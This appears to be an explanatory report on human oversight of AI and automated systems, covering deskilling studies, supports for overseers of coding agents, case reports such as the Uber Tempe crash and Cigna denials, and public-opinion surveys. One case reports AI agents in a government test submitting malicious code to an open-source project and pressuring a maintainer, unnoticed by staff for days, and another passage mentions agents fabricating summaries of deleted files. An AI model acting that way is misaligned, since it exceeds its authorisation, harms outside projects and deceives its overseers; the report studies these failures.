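The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

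A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may have caused the fall, such as a heavier workload or a change in which patients were examined without it. The study also can't show whether the doctors had just become less careful when the AI was off, which a warning to concentrate might fix in a day, or had lost an ability, which would take practice to regain.

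Evidence about language models is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot had less connectivity between brain regions, measured by electrodes on the scalp. The experiment had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the final session, in which people who had used the chatbot wrote without it and people who had not used it wrote with it. Lower connectivity during a task may simply mean that the chatbot was doing much of the work, not that using it weakened the brain.

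Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' accounts of feeling detached from the code they review. These accounts are worth taking seriously as warnings, but people who feel rusty may still perform well, and those who have lost the most skill may not notice. A better study would follow reviewers for a year, randomly assign some to do part of their work without AI, and then give everyone the same test without AI.

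### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities, and they propose six kinds of support for overseers. They don't conclude that people should stop overseeing agents.

| Kind of support | Example for a coding agent | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user writes down her own view before she sees the agent's plan | Anchoring |
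| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the user reviews all the changes together | Volume and approval fatigue |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software records whether review times fall while approvals stay the same | Fading attention that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | Developers regularly write code without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Employers enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks | Tiredness |
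| Role design | Employers drop output targets that reward quick approval | Reasons not to look closely |

An employer can use some of these tests on the agent as well as on the person. For example, the employer might plant a bug to see whether the developer finds it, and might also ask the agent to summarise a deleted file. If the agent produces a summary anyway, its reports need checking.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several supports together, but nobody has tested the combination, and some of the supports conflict. A developer who had to write down her view before each of 60 requests would soon be exhausted, so an employer would first have to reduce the number of requests. Judging first also failed to help in the heart-sound trial. Monitoring review times is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer could defeat it by leaving a request open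 without reviewing it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose separating roles so that nobody oversees work they benefit from having approved. This is a good proposal for large organisations, but it is hardly possible for the people who worry Mitchell and colleagues most, who use an agent for their own work and are the only ones watching it.

One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Authorising an action does differ from reading results, but the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people adapt to some extent, though nobody knows how well.

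Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but won't solve the problem, although others expect them to. They say a tired person won't read them, and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. The results for members of the public in Xu's skin-diagnosis study support their argument. Better logs also don't stop an employer from setting a target for approvals per hour.

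The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval can't replace attentive overseers if it depends on them for feedback. They also think some failures are unavoidable, because agents have to serve people whose needs conflict.

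Their reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but not necessarily to have them approve every step. Approving every step could do more harm than good if the agent rarely makes mistakes, as the review formula implies. One of their own suggestions fits better: specify in advance what an agent may do without asking. The user could then let it edit a draft freely and save her attention for when it asks to delete a database.

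## Case reports of human review that failed or succeeded

Accident investigators, courts and journalists sometimes reconstruct what a particular reviewer could see and do when a system failed, usually because somebody was harmed. Override statistics seldom include this detail.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was a human on the loop. Her job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

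The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 45 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected an object ahead | Kept looking down |
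| 3.9 | Came out of a curve, with Herzberg in plain view | Kept looking down |
| 2 | Passed the last point at which full braking would have stopped it in time | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes | Kept looking down |
| 1 | Still held back its brakes | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. When it detected the emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second. The engineers had added this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the driver take over, but the system didn't warn the driver during that second.

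By then nobody could have stopped the car in time, though hard braking might have slowed it enough for Herzberg to get clear. In practice, Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg without a prompt. She had responded to a warning about 19 minutes earlier, taking manual control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react. But Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*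 (2023).

The NTSB concluded that the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system was the probable cause of the crash. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly watching a system that seldom fails. Uber had made this more likely by removing the second employee from each car about five months before the crash, which let it run more cars. It also rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers.

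Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to charge the company. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

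Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had left her alone in the car.

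Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she had working brakes and enough time to use them. But Uber had given her a task at which, the NTSB says, "humans are very poor", and she was the only one to face criminal charges. After the crash, Uber made changes that punishing Vasquez would not have achieved: it put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

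### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be incorrect or fraudulent. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high. The model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so an official could review a foreign parent's file without knowing that the parent's nationality had contributed to its selection.

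Much of the harm came from the repayment demands that followed. If parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their own contribution, the authority often demanded the whole benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. An official who thought a family had made an honest mistake had little discretion to ask for less.

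The model caused only part of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency, so better review of the model's scores would not have helped them.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, studied the case for herself and correctly concluded that the authority had acted unlawfully towards a group of these parents. In 2017 she wrote a memo saying so and advising it to compensate them. She could only advise, and her superiors didn't follow the advice.

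For years, the authority treated the parents as at fault. Then a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed them. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation, and unlike in the Tempe case, no individual reviewer was blamed.

### Insurance denials in bulk

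The American health insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. The program may be too simple to count as AI, but a doctor who signs its denials has the same role as a clerk who approves a loan model's refusals.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file, and at that rate 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours in total. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

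Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits are wrong about how PxDx works and when the company uses it. Quick reviews might be harmless if the program only picked out treatments that the patient's plan never covers for that diagnosis, because a doctor would have little to judge. But the plaintiffs say Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. If it did, Cigna can't defend the quick reviews by saying they needed no medical judgement.

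No court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The judge narrowed the case and agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can't easily tell whether software or a doctor refused their claim, so this kind of review is hard to challenge.

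By August 2026, two of the six plaintiffs named in the 2025 report remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

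A separate lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth, another large insurer, of using a program's predictions to cut off older patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's predicted length. If that is accurate, an employee who regularly disagreed with the program would have missed the target, even if she was right about every patient. In early 2026, the two sides were still arguing over which evidence UnitedHealth had to produce, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

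Batch approval may be common among health insurers. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes reviewers who concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. The system then records a name and a time. According to Knight, most insurers can later prove that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can show which data and rules that person had in front of them. The article comes from a company that serves health insurers and so has an interest in describing the problem as widespread. Still, the missing records would make Arizona's requirement of individual review hard to enforce.

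### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had internet access. One agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, came under pressure to approve the code but refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

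The maintainer was a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the code could not enter the project without their approval. The maintainer could also read the code itself rather than rely on anyone's description of it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI doesn't say how long the maintainer took to decide.

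AISI's own staff did less well as overseers of the test. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the staff didn't notice it until the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They then stopped all the test runs within an hour. They could have intervened at any time, but had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran.

AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. It also warns that several cases narrowly avoided worse damage because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent. A tired maintainer with many requests to review might have approved the code.

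### Why the reviewers failed

The table compares the four reviewers. The entries for Cigna describe what ProPublica reported and the plaintiffs allege.

| Reviewer | What the person could see | Time available | Power | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver | The road, but no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact | 2 to 4 seconds, if attentive | Full control of the car | The driver, in a criminal court |
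| Dutch benefits official | The family's file, but not the reasons for its score | Unknown | Little power to reduce the repayment | At first the parents, later the government |
| Cigna doctor | A batch of claims | 1.2 seconds per claim, on average | The final decision, on paper | Nobody so far |
| Open-source maintainer | The code itself | Unknown | Could refuse the code | Nobody, as no harm followed |

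Lack of time is the obvious explanation for the Cigna denials, but it doesn't fully explain the Uber crash. Vasquez would have had seconds to react if she hadn't looked down. Uber's engineers assumed she would use those seconds, and their system didn't warn her until they were gone. Designers should therefore ask how long a reviewer has to act after learning that something is wrong, which was 0.2 seconds for an operator who depended on Uber's alarm.

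Independent information helped both the maintainer and the hotline staff in Allegheny County who had heard the calls themselves. But it doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't look at it. Vasquez, who wasn't watching the road, could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen more clearly than the system could identify her. The Dutch officials, by contrast, could read the file carefully and still not discover what had counted against the family in the model.

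A reviewer can understand the problem and still lack the authority to fix it. Palmen saw that the parents deserved compensation but couldn't order it. A benefits official with unlimited time and a full explanation of the score would still have had to deal with the all-or-nothing rule. In such a case, whoever can change the rule has to act, because another reviewer would have the same limited choice.

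The reviewers' incentives also differed. In Tempe, agreeing with the machine took the least effort because the car kept going if Vasquez did nothing. A doctor with a batch of recommended denials can finish sooner by signing them all than by opening the files. The maintainer, however, could keep the malicious code out by not approving it. This default may have mattered as much as the maintainer's skill, though one incident isn't enough to separate their effects.

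A software maintainer can safely refuse unknown code by default, but a bank can't easily do the same with loan applications. If a clerk does nothing, the applicant gets no loan, which may be the harm the clerk is there to prevent. The same problem arises when someone needs rent money or medical treatment.

### The charge of humanwashing

Companies and governments often describe a system as safe because it has a human in the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase makes systems look safer than they are. It compares the practice to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing means mentioning a person to make a system look good while leaving out its possible downsides.

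Part of their argument concerns the word "loop". A control loop, as in a remotely controlled robot, sends instructions back to the machine that supplied the information. A loan decision has no such return path, because the data come from employers, credit agencies and the applicant, and the decision doesn't routinely go back to all of them. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act. The phrase can therefore suggest control when the person only receives information.

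The Tempe crash is evidence against putting too much blame on the "loop" metaphor. Uber's car had a real control loop, with sensors, brakes and a person who could take over, so "human in the loop" would have described it accurately. The phrase would still have been falsely reassuring, because Uber hadn't made sure that one person alone in the car would stay attentive for a whole shift.

Wilson and colleagues also propose a practical test. Whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, they suggest asking:

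1. Does the person help to train the system or to make its decisions?
2. If the person helps to make decisions, what effect does this have, or what effect does someone claim it has?
3. Is there any evidence of that effect?

If the person has no evident effect on the decisions, they say, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

The allegations against Cigna fit the description of humanwashing best. The plaintiffs say the company told customers that a medical director would make decisions, when in reality medical directors took no part in them. If they prove this, it will be a clear case. The Dutch reviews fit less well. The officials' checks offered weak protection, but the scandal was mainly about how harshly the authority treated parents, and much less about what it said its reviewers did.

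Safety drivers in Uber's self-driving cars were able to intervene. In one earlier incident, a driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead. But there was little sign that Uber knew how often its drivers were paying attention. A test of whether human review has an effect would be more useful if it also measured how reliable that effect is.

The maintainer passes the test easily, and it would have been fair to say that a human was in the loop. But if someone had applied the test a week earlier, when the project had never received malicious code, the maintainer would have had no evidence of catching any, and the test would have classed a good safeguard as probable humanwashing. A company that advertises its reviewers should therefore be able to show how well they catch planted errors.

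### Failures that investigators see and successes that nobody records

A case report can show how a failure happened in more detail than most experiments can, and it can disprove a general claim. The Tempe crash shows that a trained driver with a clear view, working brakes and full authority to use them can still fail. The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can stop an attack by a modern AI agent. Neither case shows how often human review fails or succeeds.

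Cases become public mainly because somebody was hurt or sued, so public cases overrepresent failures. We know about the maintainer's success only because the code came from a government test and AISI reviewed all 122 runs to find out what its agents had done. If an ordinary attacker had sent the same code, probably nobody would have written about the refusal.

Uber's drivers may have prevented many accidents in the same unnoticed way. Its test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and Vasquez and other drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The investigators didn't report how many of those people the cars would have hit if the drivers hadn't taken over.

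Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used its in-car cameras to identify 18 drivers who had broken its rules on phones. Uber couldn't say how many drivers it had checked, because it kept records only when it found a violation. If managers had looked at recordings of 20 drivers, nearly all of them were breaking the rules, but if they had looked at 200, fewer than one in ten were. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask people who check AI decisions, in surveys, how often they override the system, and to watch them at work. Employers would also have to record the checks that turn up nothing.

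## Surveys and interviews on human involvement

In recent polls, most Americans say they don't want AI to make important decisions alone. The polls are less clear about what people want instead. Someone who objects to an automated refusal may want a clerk to decide without any AI, check the model's recommendation, or hear a complaint afterwards.

### Deciding, checking or hearing a complaint

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 US adults about the use of AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call in these decisions without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't be used at all. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final call was 34% for hiring and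 26% for parole.

A human in the loop is that middle option. Even if everyone who would accept AI alone also accepted it with a human, fewer than 44% would accept this arrangement in hiring and fewer than 36% in parole. A law that requires a reviewer would therefore disappoint the largest group, who want no AI in the decision. The figures are approximate because the researchers used quotas and weighting instead of a random sample.

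Pew Research Center (2023) also asked about two stages of hiring separately. Americans had mixed views on AI reviewing applications but largely opposed letting it make the final decision. According to Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023), more than 70% of about 11,000 adults opposed AI making the final decision, and around two-thirds wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions.

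People seem more willing to combine humans and AI in medicine. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a random sample of 1,397 US adults what they would prefer "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI.

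Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, reads this result as a lack of trust in AI. But respondents may instead expect a person and an AI to be more accurate together than the AI alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that this expectation is often wrong when the AI is better than the person. The word "combination" also leaves open who makes the final decision, so the 81% could include people who want a radiologist to approve every result and people who want the AI to check the radiologist.

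Many people want only humans to handle their treatment. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 adults, 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

A Johns Hopkins University survey comes closest to covering appeals. More than 73% of 2,122 US adults wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026). A bank could meet that demand with a clerk who only answers the telephone. To learn whether people want the clerk to be able to reverse a refusal, researchers should include that power in the question.

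British surveys show similar unease about welfare decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do public think about AI* (2023), a review of earlier research, found consistent concern about AI in decisions that affect people's lives, such as eligibility for benefits. In ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), the polling company's technology director says that people in a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 UK adults were quick to support AI when a human was in the loop and the use was clearly explained. She mentions the two conditions together, so her summary doesn't show how much a human in the loop increases support beyond a clear explanation.

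### Who decides, and who wins

A survey experiment can separate people's wish for a human decision-maker from their wish for a good result by randomly assigning them slightly different stories. For example, 400 people might be asked to imagine applying for a loan. Each reads that either a clerk or a model made the decision, and that the bank either granted or refused the loan. They then rate the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

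| Invented average ratings | Loan granted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk decided | 6 | 4 |
| Model decided | 5 | 3 |

In this example, people rate a decision one point fairer when the clerk makes it instead of the model, whatever the outcome, and two points fairer when the loan is granted, whoever decides. Researchers can separate other motives in the same way. They can test whether people care about accuracy by telling some participants that the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, and whether people care about a fair procedure by telling others that they can appeal.

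The best-known early experiments are the nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The objection was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, which resembles the dignity argument's requirement for someone who can understand what is at stake. Bigman and Gray also tried limiting the machine to advice and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

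Later studies found exceptions. For *In AI We Trust?* (2020), Araujo and colleagues gave a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios about media, health and justice. The participants were concerned about the risks of automated decisions in general, but when they judged specific decisions, they often rated AI at least as highly as human experts. A poll about "AI in parole decisions" may therefore find more opposition than people would feel towards a particular decision made by AI.

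People's willingness to accept an algorithm's decisions also depends on how they view the human alternative. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021), Bigman, Gray and colleagues ran four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. When the researchers emphasised inequality in medical outcomes, participants became more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first. Someone who expects a clerk to be prejudiced may likewise prefer an algorithm.

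Gray also contributed to *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), in which Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of a *New York Times* advice columnist. This makes it harder to argue that people think moral advice from machines is useless, but it is consistent with the 2018 result because a reader can ignore advice.

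In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin and colleagues report ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects them. People were less pleased with an acceptance when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, but the difference was smaller after a rejection. Yalcin and colleagues explain that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when a human has judged them, and can easily blame a rejection on anyone or anything. If so, having a human decide improves the feelings of successful applicants most, although they need protection least.

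People can also overlook unfairness when a decision favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than the effect of telling them the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. A bank that surveys only its borrowers will therefore get higher fairness ratings for its model than if it surveyed everyone who applied.

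### Acceptance and protection

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) tested directly whether a human in the loop makes algorithmic decisions more acceptable. People read many short descriptions of government decisions, which varied in importance, oversight, data and errors, and rated how legitimate each decision was. Adding a human in the loop raised perceived legitimacy, most of all for important decisions such as those about parole, policing and healthcare. It did so even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors.

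So a reviewer can make people accept a system without making it any safer. Suppose two banks require a clerk to approve every refusal a model makes. At one, the clerks correct 70% of the wrongful refusals, and at the other they correct 5%. A customer who knows only that a clerk approves each one would have no reason to trust one bank more than the other. This is why a company can benefit from humanwashing, and it supports Green's worry that a reviewer's presence lends legitimacy to a faulty algorithm.

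Most people are also badly placed to judge whether reviewers prevent harm, because they don't know where organisations use AI. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports on a UK survey of 3,513 people in which 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% knew about the use of AI in welfare benefits. The survey used a random-sample panel in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that people were unsure whether AI played a part in their healthcare and wanted to be told if it did.

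Public opinion still matters, because people who regard a decision as illegitimate may refuse a treatment, stop applying for a benefit or vote against the government that bought the software. People's views are also direct evidence about social correctness, which depends on the norms of those affected. But those views can't establish how many errors a reviewer catches.

Some safeguards besides a reviewer increase acceptance. In the same British survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). Martin and Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2023), an experiment on companies' decisions, found that an appeal process made bad outcomes more acceptable, whereas notices and impact assessments generally made little difference.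 An appeal process helped little if the decision relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Reviewers know more than the public about how they use AI, but they can misjudge its influence. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. All the recruiters had used generative AI in hiring, and they overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks.

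Those tasks included writing the job description, the interview questions and the scoring sheet, and summarising what candidates said. One recruiter put AI summaries in candidates' files for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A director said his team had used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong, which led to inappropriate rankings even though humans had done the scoring. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes what recruiters look for and what they see before they make a choice.

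Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applications and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did what she told it to. But a person can be responsible for a decision without controlling it, as in a moral crumple zone. If the agent rejected a good candidate, she could correct the mistake only by checking its rejections. A different recruiter said she didn't necessarily double-check the applicants her own filter removed.

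The law may not cover this kind of influence. Surati and colleagues point out that a recruiter can truthfully say a human made the final decision, even if AI structured every step before it. A narrow reading of a ban on "solely" automated decisions would not cover this case. The same problem would arise at the bank if a clerk decided every loan herself but saw only an AI summary of each file, and one summary left out the letter about the bankrupt employer.

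Many of the recruiters hadn't freely chosen to use AI either. Some had managers who set goals for using it, and others felt they needed it to handle the large number of applications that candidates had written with AI. They had also come to distrust CVs that fitted the job too well. Several therefore relied more on instinct and on whether someone would suit the company's culture, which can reintroduce prejudice. One executive, by contrast, had been reluctant to hire a candidate because a colleague already knew her, but hired her after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well in a test.

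The interviews show how AI can shape a hiring decision, but not how often it changes who gets the job, because the researchers didn't compare decisions made with and without it. They messaged 560 people to find 19 of the 22 participants, so the sample may be unusual. Participants might also have understated their reliance on AI to seem more professional. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' accounts of their reliance on AI did not match their choices.

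### Engineers who expect to step back

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government in March and April 2026. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default for AI in software engineering. Many expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as confidence grew. One bank's policy requires a human in the loop for all AI systems, and the engineering lead there accepted the slowdown in return for lower risk.

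A consultant on underwater vehicles wanted to "incrementally release the human" once people had confidence in a system. He described a case where engineers did this too early, giving a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. During a later test, the vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency cut-off. The cut-off protected the vehicle, but repeating the controlled tests might have revealed the fault sooner.

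In defence, the main limit was legal. An architect of surveillance systems said that national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal autonomous decisions, but he expected the rules to change quickly in an active conflict.

The practitioners' main practical complaint was that AI produces work faster than people can check it. One said the output is right eight times out of ten, with no reliable way to know which two are wrong. A reviewer would therefore have to check all ten. Some interviewees also said that AI makes senior engineers more productive, while junior engineers lack the understanding to validate its output. If companies then train fewer juniors, they will later have fewer people who can review AI's work.

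The research teams found these experienced interviewees largely through professional contacts, so their views don't show how common the problems are. The teams also used language models to help summarise the interviews, but they checked the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts.

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight AI experts and on the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot. The chatbot first drew its answers from manuals, which often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The team rebuilt it around human-written procedures and gave support staff a way to update its topics and record questions it couldn't answer. The staff could then improve many future answers without approving each one.

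The study found that people kept renegotiating who had authority over the system, often outside their formal roles. It also found that human evaluation took so long that teams used it selectively, particularly when automatic scores disagreed with what they saw in practice. This is a sensible way to save time, but reviewers may not see an offensive answer that scored well until a customer complains.
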